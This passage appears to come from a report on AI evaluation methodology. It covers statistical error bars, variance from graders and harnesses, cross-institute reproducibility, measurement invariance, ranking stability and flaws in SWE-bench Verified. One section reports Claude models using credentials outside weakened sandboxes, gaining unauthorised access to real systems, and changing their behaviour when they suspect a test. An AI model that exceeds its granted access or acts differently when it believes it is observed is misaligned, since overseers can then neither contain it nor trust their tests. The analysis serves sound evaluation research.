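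Zhou and colleagues' advice to spend money on new problems suits someone who wants a precise score for one model, but a developer comparing two versions may gain more from repeating the same problems. Neither method can separate leaderboard entries whose scores are very close. Even with paired comparisons, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring entries on their leaderboard.

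### What a mixed model adds

The formulas above need nothing more than averages. Keller and colleagues compared such methods with a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), which is common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the chance $p_{ij}$ that model $j$ gets question $i$ right depends on the model's ability $a_j$ and the question's difficulty $d_i$:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j - d_i.$$

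The left-hand side is the log-odds, which can take any value while the probability stays between 0 and 1. The method is "mixed" because it estimates each ability as a fixed number but treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. Once an evaluator has estimated the curve, they can calculate the model's generalised accuracy, which is how often it would succeed on a new draw of questions.

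Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). According to NIST's web summary of the same title, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the GLMM and the simple averages gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy, but the GLMM's intervals were narrower. For benchmark accuracy, the common practice of dividing the standard deviation of the results by $\sqrt{n}$ gave intervals that were too wide. Like the two chatbots in the invented case, some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

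The GLMM's estimates also show that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models. Questions that their writers had labelled "expert" were, at the median, about as hard for the models as those labelled "undergrad - hard". People and models may find different questions hard, or the labels may be wrong.

Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard show why it is useful to separate $B$ from $W$. Models averaged about 83 per cent on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models were fairly consistent on any given table question, but some table questions were much harder than others. The logic questions were closer in difficulty, but the models were less consistent on each one. A tester who can pay for more answers should therefore write new table questions, but repeating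 the existing logic questions may work nearly as well as writing new ones.

The narrower intervals come from extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes that if one question is harder than another for one model, it is harder for every model. That assumption fails if one model is unusually good at chemistry, and that model's interval may then be too narrow. NIST limits its finding to GLMMs that are "well specified", though the method gives evaluators ways to check some of its assumptions. A small laboratory without a statistician can get valid, though somewhat wider, intervals from the simple formulas.

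### Choices that more questions cannot average out

Both standard errors include only the variation that comes from changing the questions and the attempts. But the tester also chose a grader, and another competent tester might have chosen a different one. Suppose that scores from different graders have a standard deviation of 3 points. In the invented case, the standard error for generalised accuracy with one grader then rises from 2.4 to 3.8 points. With 2,000 questions instead of 200, the formula without graders gives 0.8 points while the true figure is 3.1, so the published error bar is much less accurate than it was with 200 questions.

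*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured score variation on AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots' answers are safe. Three AI models judged 141 answers, using several wordings of the grading instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 per cent of the uncertainty in the average score. Another 29 per cent came from judges disagreeing about particular answers or reacting differently to the wording. In this test and one of political ideology, standard errors calculated the usual way were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than those that included such choices. Using three judges and three wordings would have roughly halved the standard error, at nine times the cost.

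Three judges are too few to show how much judges differ in general, so these percentages are rough. But the three judge-related shares still added up to between 68 and 83 per cent whichever judge Messing dropped.

For agents, the harness is another such choice. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 agent benchmarks. They calculated the reliability of the rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the order would stay the same under new test conditions. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete products (a model in a particular harness), and between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models regardless of harness. An unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the figures for models by at most 0.10.

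Nine of the benchmarks had only two or three harnesses each, so the estimates of harness effects are imprecise. Adding more tasks would help little because the missing information is about other harnesses. A buyer who will use the same product the testers used can rely on these rankings much more than a developer who plans to use the model in their own harness.

### Three institutes test one model

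The variation described so far can occur within one laboratory. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot across several. In October and November 2024, government AI safety institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested whether they would get the same results from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

On GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, the three institutes used nearly the same method. Each showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Yet their first results differed by more than 5 percentage points. After sharing their code and reading the transcripts together, the teams traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on the length of its reasoning.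 Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent. The American result was 96.4, with a margin of 0.5 points, and the British one was 94.8, with a margin of 0.6.

The correction to Singapore's score was more than ten times the size of either margin. Those margins match the standard errors for one attempt at each of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, so they cover only chance in the questions and answers, not errors from a program that misread answers. The institutes also used the same questions, so the part of the margin that reflects the choice of questions is irrelevant to the differences between their scores. Like the thermometer that always reads one degree too high, Singapore's first test could have had good repeatability despite the error.

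The second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, consists of questions about short texts, including some that cannot be answered from the text. Its F1 score measures how well the words of the model's answer match those of the reference answer. On this benchmark, the institutes deliberately prompted the model differently.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
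| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

No amount of debugging would close this gap, because none of the three results is a mistake. The American team had spent extra time on finding instructions that suited the benchmark, so its score is closer to what the model can do with expert help. The British score is closer to what a casual user would get. The institutes responded by reporting a range of results across prompting strategies. (How far a model's answers depend on wording is also a trait of the system, which some users will want to know in its own right.)

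Messing found that the wording of grading instructions mattered very little on average, but used only wordings that kept the task, the answer format and the amount of reasoning the same. The SQuAD results don't necessarily conflict with this, because the American institute changed the amount of reasoning as well as the instructions. Two laboratories that want to compare their scores have to agree on such settings beforehand. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has since published general advice for evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

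The pilot tested one model on benchmarks where leading models already scored near the maximum. It shows that expert teams can fail to reproduce each other's results even when they meet every week, but three results per benchmark are too few to estimate how large the differences usually are.

### Agents, judges and broken environments

Laboratories' results can differ for more reasons when they test agents, because the test needs working tools and a grader that can follow a long series of actions. The network's 2025 exercise examined both problems. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* summarises it, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

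In one half of the exercise, two agents faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages, which tested whether they would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two AI judges and human annotators marked each record as a pass or a fail. One judge differed from the humans in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent. Across languages, the rates ranged from 15 to 36 per cent for the first judge and from 23 to 41 per cent for the second. The second judge's developer claims support only for English.

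These figures look better than they are, because even graders who guess will often agree. Humans passed the agents about 35 per cent of the time. A judge that passed the same share at random would disagree with the humans in about 45 per cent of cases. Assuming a 35 per cent pass rate for the judge as well, disagreement rates of 23 and 28 per cent correspond to kappas of about 0.5 and 0.4, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

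The direction of the errors matters more to the final score than their number. If a judge wrongly passes as many records as it wrongly fails, the errors cancel out in the pass rate. In most languages, though, the judges were more lenient than the humans, which makes agents look safer than they are. For example, when some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask for clarification, humans failed them for partly complying, while some judges passed them because the harm was not complete. In Mandarin Chinese, both judges were stricter than the humans, so differences in safety scores between languages would partly reflect how strict the judges were in each language.

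The human labels are also an imperfect standard. Annotators sometimes disagreed about the same record, and some marked cases as impossible to assess more readily than others did. Each combination of agent and language was run only once.

The other half of the exercise tested two models, E and F, on hacking puzzles. Each model attempted each of the 79 puzzles in the Intercode set ten times. Model E solved 39 of the puzzles in some attempts but not others, and model F did the same on 45. That is about half the puzzles, whereas Zhou and colleagues' models gave mixed results on a fifth of programming problems. Those models had half as many attempts, though, and so fewer chances for a mixed result. After about five attempts, further attempts did not noticeably reduce the uncertainty in the success rate.

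Problems with the test caused some of the failures. Seah and colleagues searched the records of failed Intercode attempts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and found signs of a test environment fault in 13 per cent of model E's failures and 40 per cent of model F's. In one puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this caused four out of ten attempts to fail. In another, the environment could not reach a file on the internet that opened normally in a browser, and both models failed all ten times.

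A phrase in a record does not prove that the fault caused the failure, and a more capable agent might have found a way round it. But the faults could have changed the order of the models. In a related set of runs, model E solved 67.5 per cent of Intercode attempts and model F 56.5 per cent. If each model's share of faulty failures was the same in these runs as in those discussed above, and all of those attempts would otherwise have succeeded, model E would have scored about 72 per cent and model F about 74. The true effect was probably much smaller, but a reader cannot work out how small from the published scores alone.

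Two accounts of the exercise disagree about how temperature affected the models' accuracy. UK AISI states in its summary that model F became less accurate at higher temperatures while model E was largely unaffected. Seah and colleagues report the opposite. They note that model F ran with two further settings that restrict its choice of words, which may have made it less sensitive to temperature.

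### How scoring errors compound

An agent's score can lose validity at several stages of a test, and Caban (2026) argues in *Measurement Without Validity* that these losses multiply. Caban rates three stages from 0 to 1: how well the tasks represent the ability in question, how closely simulated users behave like real ones, and how well the grader agrees with an independent standard. The validity of the whole test is at most the product of the three ratings. If they are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the test's validity is at most 0.42, but an evaluator who checked only the grader would put it at 0.75.

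A simpler model, with invented numbers, shows what multiplication does to a score. Suppose an agent can truly complete a share $t$ of the tasks. Faults in the environment spoil 10 per cent of the attempts that would have succeeded. The grader then fails 5 per cent of the real successes and passes 20 per cent of the real failures. The measured score is

$$0.20 + t \times 0.90 \times (1 - 0.05 - 0.20) = 0.20 + 0.675\,t.$$

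An agent that can complete 70 per cent of the tasks scores 67 per cent, which is close only because the lenient grader happens to make up for the faulty environment. An agent that can complete 50 per cent scores 54 per cent. Together, the two errors multiply every gap between agents by 0.675, so the real gap of 20 points shrinks to 13.5. Errors at different stages can therefore compound in a comparison between agents even when they cancel out in one agent's score.

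Caban's own bound is harder to interpret. It multiplies quantities of different kinds, such as a share of sound tasks and a coefficient of agreement, and assumes that the stages fail independently. Caban calls it a heuristic, not a theorem, and could not calculate it in full for any of the five benchmark configurations that Caban examined. For tau-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service test tau2-bench, the task rating is 0.62, because agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks. The rating for simulated users is 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but it comes from the retail tasks, so multiplying it by the task rating would not give a valid figure for either the airline or the retail tasks.

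The evidence on graders is firmer. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Caban picked the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the share across the field may differ. One of the surveyed studies used such a measure, kappa, to compare several graders with people. Two human annotators had a kappa of 0.84 with each other, while a single AI judge reached 0.57 and a panel of three AI judges reached 0.43, so adding judges did not guarantee better agreement. A program that searched answers for the expected words reached 0.05, barely better than chance. Such a program would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" as an answer to a question about the capital of France.

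In a study by Vaghasiya and colleagues, three experts reviewed 496 task records from four tool-use benchmarks and found that the official verdict was wrong in 92 of them (18.5 per cent). Rule-based graders often rejected correct work because the agent had reached the goal by an unexpected route. AI judges sometimes credited agents with work they had not done. The review took 89 hours of the experts' time, or about 11 minutes per task.

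The proposed remedy splits the grader's job between a program and an AI judge. The program first checks the facts, such as whether a calendar contains the right appointment. The AI judge then assesses only what a program cannot, such as whether the agent explained itself clearly, and it cannot overrule a failed check. In its designers' trials, this grader agreed with experts 95.5 per cent of the time, but nobody else has yet shown that it does as well on tasks the designers did not choose.

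## Whether a score means the same thing for different systems

A grader that wrongly fails one in ten correct answers from every system lowers all the scores but does not change the ranking. If the grader instead rejects any answer longer than a page, it lowers a wordy chatbot's score but not a terse one's. A buyer choosing between these two chatbots should worry more about the page limit, because it can change which one scores higher.

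### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same construct on the same scale for every system compared. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) uses a formal definition that Meredith published in 1993:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\ g) = F(X \mid \xi = y).$$

Here $X$ is the test result, $\xi$ is the construct, such as honesty, $g$ is the group the test-taker belongs to, and $F$ is the distribution of results. If an evaluator already knows how honest a system is, knowing which system it is should not help them predict its score.

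Invariance can fail on a single question. Two systems may have the same overall ability but different chances of getting that question right, which test designers call differential item functioning. In the simple mixed model, the log-odds of success are ability minus difficulty. Differential item functioning adds a term that belongs to one system and one question:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j - d_i + s_{ij}.$$

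Suppose the tax office compares chatbot A, with an ability of 1.2, and chatbot B, with an ability of 1.0, on questions that all have a difficulty of 0. On an ordinary question, A succeeds 77 per cent of the time and B 73 per cent. But half the questions ask for the answer as a completed form, and the harness can read only the layout that B uses. For A, $s$ is −1 on those questions, which lowers its success rate on them to 55 per cent. A scores 66 per cent overall, while B still scores 73. B scores higher than A whenever forms make up more than about 17 per cent of the test.

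If every question called for a form, the evaluator couldn't detect the problem from the results. Lowering $s$ by 1 on all questions gives the same probabilities as lowering A's ability by 1, so no statistical method can separate the two. The evaluator must either use anchor items, which are questions they have good reason to think are unaffected, or change the harness and test again.

Whether the extra term is an error depends on the claim. If the office needs forms in that layout, A's failures are real and B is the better purchase. If the office wants to say that B knows more tax law, counting those failures is an error.

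In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for interactions between models and questions in the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. On one yes-or-no task, BgGPT was right on all 122 questions whose answer was "Yes" and wrong on all 128 whose answer was "No". Hebrew-Gemma did exactly the reverse. This is the pattern one would see if BgGPT always answered "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always answered "No", yet their scores of 49 and 51 per cent look like those of two models with the same modest ability.

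Two stronger models, a version of Phi-3 and one from DeepSeek, answered 3,253 and 3,239 questions correctly, but on 2,158 questions only one of them was right. Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model gained or lost depending on which answer was correct, then removed this effect from the scores. Phi-3 then fell from 396th place to 814th, and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th.

The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the true one. In a separate test that scored 17 models by the letter labels of the answers, a similar adjustment reduced the ranking's correlation with one based on the answers' text from 0.98 to 0.88. The method is good at finding a problem, but fixing it requires changing the test.

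Invariance is especially doubtful when people and models take the same test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Dorner and colleagues in which three language models answered a standard personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, by up to 1.5 points on the questionnaire's scale. A model's high score for conscientiousness may therefore reflect a readiness to agree rather than the tidy habits it may reflect in a person.

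### Harnesses, budgets and tuning

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, in a standardised harness and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. If every model gained equally from the better harness, their ranking would stay the same. To check how far this holds, Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks would match between two harnesses, where 1 is full agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Both estimates are rough, and the 95 per cent interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58.

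Measures of trustworthiness may also depend on the harness. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 cases about banking conduct rules in each of five harnesses. Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant model in a harness that included a reviewer (93.6 per cent) and the least compliant in one where models could read the bank's policy only by searching for it (82.1 per cent). For deepseek-v4.1-flash, the harness made no detectable difference. The evidence that harnesses affect models differently is only suggestive (p = 0.07 in the overall test).

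Some reported harness effects may be mostly noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 depending on the harness. But when the experimenters reran a Claude Sonnet model with nothing changed, its score moved from 0.73 to 0.87, a swing about half as large. Scores can also depend more on the model than on the harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which five harnesses spanned 4.9 points with the model fixed, while twelve models spanned 16.8 points with the harness fixed. On that benchmark, a difference in harness could explain a 3-point lead but is unlikely to explain a 15-point one.

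Harnesses differ far more in how many tokens they use than in how many tasks they solve. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that the choice of harness changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40. The same model's pass rate differed by only 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. The harnesses therefore look almost equal when tokens are unlimited. If the limit were just enough for the harness that uses the fewest tokens, the one that uses the most would run out partway through many tasks. Vats and Golev did not test such a limit, but they recommend choosing a model and harness together, by their pass rate within a fixed budget of tokens and time.

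Even when every system gets the same budget, the comparison depends on the unit in which the budget is set. A token limit favours a terse model, and a dollar limit favours a cheap one. The evaluator should limit the resource that will be scarce when the system is used, or report scores at several budgets.

Tuning effort is harder to equalise because published scores rarely record it. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?*, one harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter, the code that connects it to the benchmark, and 73.4 per cent with a full one. The advantage from tuning is usually much smaller. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that developers' own scores for Claude and Gemini models are 2 to 4 per cent higher than the best open-source results for models of the same generation. It attributes the difference to work on prompts,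 candidate selection and computing power. A difference of that size can still change the order of close competitors. If a company spends a month on prompts for its own model and an afternoon on its rival's, part of its published lead will come from the extra tuning.

### One harness for all, or the best for each

An evaluator can run every model in one common harness or run each in the harness that suits it best.

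A common harness gives every model the same tools, prompts and limits. It supports the claim that one model does better than another in that harness, which is what an agency needs if it has already built the harness and is choosing a model for it. But the harness can still favor some models over others. In the banking test, qwen3.8-flash-next came first or last depending on which common harness was used.

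Scores from the best harness for each model support claims about what the models can do when experts set them up. This matters to buyers of finished products and to evaluators who need to rule out a dangerous ability, since a determined attacker will not settle for a poor harness. However, the scores then also depend on the engineers' skill and patience. Evaluators can limit this effect by allowing the same number of working hours and practice runs for each model, and by publishing the common-harness scores alongside.

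To claim that one model is better than another whatever the harness, an evaluator has to run each model in several. Let $V_M$ be the variance between models that persists across harnesses, and $V_{MH}$ the variance from particular pairings of model and harness. In the formula that Hardy and colleagues use, the reliability of a model ranking from $h$ harnesses and unlimited tasks is

$$\frac{V_M}{V_M + V_{MH}/h}.$$

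If the two variances are equal, one harness gives a reliability of 0.5 at best, and four give 0.8.

Testing one finished product avoids this problem, but the results apply only to the configuration tested. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) advises retesting the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes.

### Refusals and languages

Suppose two chatbots each receive 100 harmless tax questions. Chatbot A refuses 30 and gets 56 of the other 70 right. Chatbot B answers all 100 and gets 70 right. B leads by 70 per cent to 56 if refusals count as failures, but A leads by 80 per cent to 70 if the tester leaves them out. On a test of harmful requests, A's habit of refusing would give it a high safety score.

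*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* cites refusal rates of about 30 per cent when major language models took questionnaires written for people. The simplest way to handle refusals is to record them as a separate outcome, as the graders did in the exercise described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). An evaluator can then count them in whichever way the claim being made requires.

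In that exercise, the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages with prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The automated grades looked fairly similar across languages, apart from outliers in categories such as privacy. People who knew the languages checked the answers and found discrepancies in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The similar grades were therefore weak evidence of similar safety across languages.

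Translation can also change how hard a question is. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models the same questions in up to 11 languages. To correct for the overall difficulty of each language, they used as anchor items the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. After this correction, 48.3 per cent of the remaining questions in MGSM, a maths test, were significantly easier or harder in translation than in English. For Global MMLU, a knowledge test, the figure was 31.8 per cent on average and 69 per cent in Swahili. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for larger models.

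When a question becomes harder for every model, the models' ranking within one language changes little. Subsets of questions that Dhar and colleagues selected in one language ranked the models much as the full test did in another, with a median correlation of 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global MMLU. The added difficulty matters more when someone compares scores across languages, for example to conclude that a chatbot is less accurate in Swahili than in English, because part of that gap may come from the translation.

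### Systems that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and some models recognise tests more often than others. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being evaluated. If two models differ in evaluation invariance, the same test measures something different in each.

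Anthropic tested Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach). Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) described the result as a lower tendency to escape in controlled tests. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which may make its score harder to compare with theirs. In a separate government test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, according to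 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026).

The comparison shows that Mythos 5.2 misused outside resources far less often than Mythos 5 in these scenarios. It cannot establish whether Mythos 5.2 or Opus 5.5 does so less often, because an evaluator would need about 60,000 scenarios per model to tell 3.1 from 3.3 per cent with the usual confidence. It also cannot show how often Mythos 5.2 would misuse outside resources in a setting that it took to be real.

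A simple calculation shows how wide that last gap is. If a model never misuses outside resources when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 43 per cent of scenarios, an overall misuse rate of 3.1 per cent means a rate of 5.4 per cent in the other scenarios. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of scenarios, the rate in the others is 78 per cent. For suspicion alone to explain the whole fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent, it would have to prevent misuse in about 92 per cent of scenarios.

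Both shares were measured, but not in the sandbox test, and they count different things. The 96 per cent includes every case in which the model considered that it might be in a test. The 43 per cent, which cheema takes from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, is the share of audit transcripts in which readings of the model's internal state linked its awareness of a test to a particular choice. The equivalent figures for three earlier models were 32 to 36 per cent. The 43 per cent is closer to what the calculation needs because it counts only awareness linked to a choice, and if it were used, most of the improvement over Mythos 5 would remain. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

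A model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse as well as better, so the direction of the bias is uncertain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. A model that believes it is in an exercise may attempt things it would avoid elsewhere, in which case the test overstates the danger. Questionnaires have the opposite bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* cites evidence that models shift their answers towards socially desirable ones by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they detect signs of an evaluation, and that more capable models shift further. Evaluators could estimate the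 effect for each model by running the same scenarios with more and fewer signs of a test.

A sandbox escape rate depends on which act the evaluator counts as an escape. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases but went on to misaligned behaviour far less often than earlier models did. Simple changes to the agent's deployment cut the rate of reaching outside by a factor of up to 25. A buyer comparing two companies' escape rates would need to know what each company counted as an escape and what it told its model about the sandbox.

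### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

On a leaderboard that combines many tasks, the order of two systems can also depend on which other systems are included. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for merging any set of rankings of three or more candidates can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that the order of two candidates should not depend on a third.

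Many leaderboards rank models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins across all tasks. In one example, Zhang and Hardt compare three models, here called W, X and Y, on nine tasks and then add a fourth, Z.

| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order after Z joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | W, X, Y | W, X, Z, Y |
| 3 | X, Y, W | X, Z, Y, W |
| 2 | Y, W, X | Y, W, X, Z |

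At first W and X share first place with 10 wins each. After Z joins, X leads with 19 wins to W's 16. Neither W nor X has changed, but X beats Z on all nine tasks and W beats Z on only six.

Zhang and Hardt then measured two properties of real benchmarks. Diversity is how much the ranking of models differs from task to task. Sensitivity is how far the overall ranking can move after changes that should not matter, such as adding weaker models to a win-rate leaderboard. For leaderboards that average scores, the change was to replace part of a task's answer key with random answers, which narrows the gaps between models on that task but keeps their order. The two properties had a correlation of 0.96 for leaderboards that average scores and 0.61 for win-rate leaderboards. On OpenLLM, where rankings differed greatly between tasks, a model could move by 86 per cent of the length of the leaderboard.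 On SuperGLUE, where rankings were mostly similar, the maximum was 33 per cent. These are the worst cases a computer search found, and ordinary changes would usually have a smaller effect.

This finding is compatible with the advice of Hardy and colleagues to pool diverse benchmarks, because the two results concern different properties of a ranking. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine agent benchmarks, instead of one, would raise the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. They are estimating how well the ranking would carry over to other agent tasks, and a ranking from a single benchmark can be very stable while carrying over badly. Zhang and Hardt take the set of tasks as given and ask how easily the order can be changed. A diverse leaderboard can therefore be the better guide to general performance even if changing the weights or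 the entrants reorders it more easily.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, examined when models can be ranked stably across several metrics, including accuracy, running time and length of output. When they ordered models by average rank across the metrics, adding one model reversed the order of two others on 44 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Majority voting avoids this because it compares two models at a time and places the one that does better on more metrics first, regardless of any other model. But it can produce a cycle, with GPT-4 ahead of Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 ahead of GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 ahead of GPT-4.

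Circles appeared more often when the metrics were less alike. With three measures of accuracy, majority voting always gave a consistent order. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it did so in 81 per cent of cases. A set of trustworthiness metrics that covers privacy, fairness and robustness is likely to be closer to the second case. When there is no consistent order, Gordienko and colleagues suggest that evaluators look for a single model that beats every other, and publish a shortlist if there isn't one. Of 80 datasets from another collection, OpenML, 40 gave a consistent order, another 21 had a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 allowed the models to be narrowed to a shortlist.

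## Keeping a scale stable as models and tests change

If a tax office reuses the same 200 questions to check whether this year's chatbot is better than last year's, the questions may measure less than they did a year ago, or measure something else. This can happen because models have improved, the questions have spread across the internet and the company behind the chatbot has updated it.

### How a fixed test wears out

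Scores near the maximum leave little room to show improvement. If the log-odds of success are ability minus difficulty, as in the simple mixed model, a gain in ability of 0.5 logits (the unit of log-odds) raises the chance of success on a question from 50 to 62 per cent, but from 95 to only 97 per cent. On a 200-question test, the gain from 50 per cent adds about 24 right answers, while the gain from 95 per cent adds about four, few enough for chance to hide easily. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off for test designers, who can choose questions of similar difficulty to make a test sensitive to a narrow range of ability, or vary the difficulty to cover a wide range with few questions at each level. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

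Errors in the answer key also matter more as models improve. Suppose the key rejects correct answers on a fraction $e$ of the questions, and a model truly answers a fraction $t$ correctly. If the bad keys are spread evenly and no wrong answer happens to match one, the share of recorded failures that are the key's fault is

$$\frac{te}{1-t+te}.$$

If 5 per cent of a test's answer key is wrong, then 5 per cent of the answers marked wrong are actually right for a model that is right half the time. That share rises to 49 per cent for a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, and to 83 per cent for one that is right 99 per cent of the time.

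Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, raises scores without raising ability. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) compares it to coaching for human exams. A test that developers treat as a target may come to measure familiarity with the test.

A company can replace the model behind a product, or change its hidden instructions, without changing the product's name. Even a model with fixed, downloadable weights may perform differently on another company's servers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looks for a host that runs such a model stably and correctly before testing it, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

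The tax office could watch for silent changes by asking its 200 questions every month, with five attempts at each. With the within-question variance of 0.08 from the earlier example, the difference between two monthly scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.08/1000}$, or 1.3 points, if nothing has changed. A drop of 3 points would be good evidence that the chatbot or the harness had changed. The office could miss a smaller drop, or a change in a topic that the questions do not cover.

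### SWE-bench Verified, 2024 to 2026

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the project's code from before developers fixed the bug. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will grade it. The fix succeeds only if certain failing tests now pass and the tests that already passed still pass. Some of these tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers reviewing each one. In August 2024, OpenAI published 500 of these problems as SWE-bench Verified, which soon became a standard way to report coding ability.

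Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were responsible, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

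The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of these problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features missing from the description, as when a description covered one bug and the tests covered three. The remaining 5.1 per cent had other flaws.

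The flawed problems number about 82, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass any of them without knowing the original repair, the highest possible score without that knowledge would be about 84 per cent, only 3 points above the record. The real limit may be higher, because some flawed problems were extremely difficult rather than impossible. The audit did not cover the other 362 problems, but o3 could solve those consistently, so their tests must accept at least some solutions.

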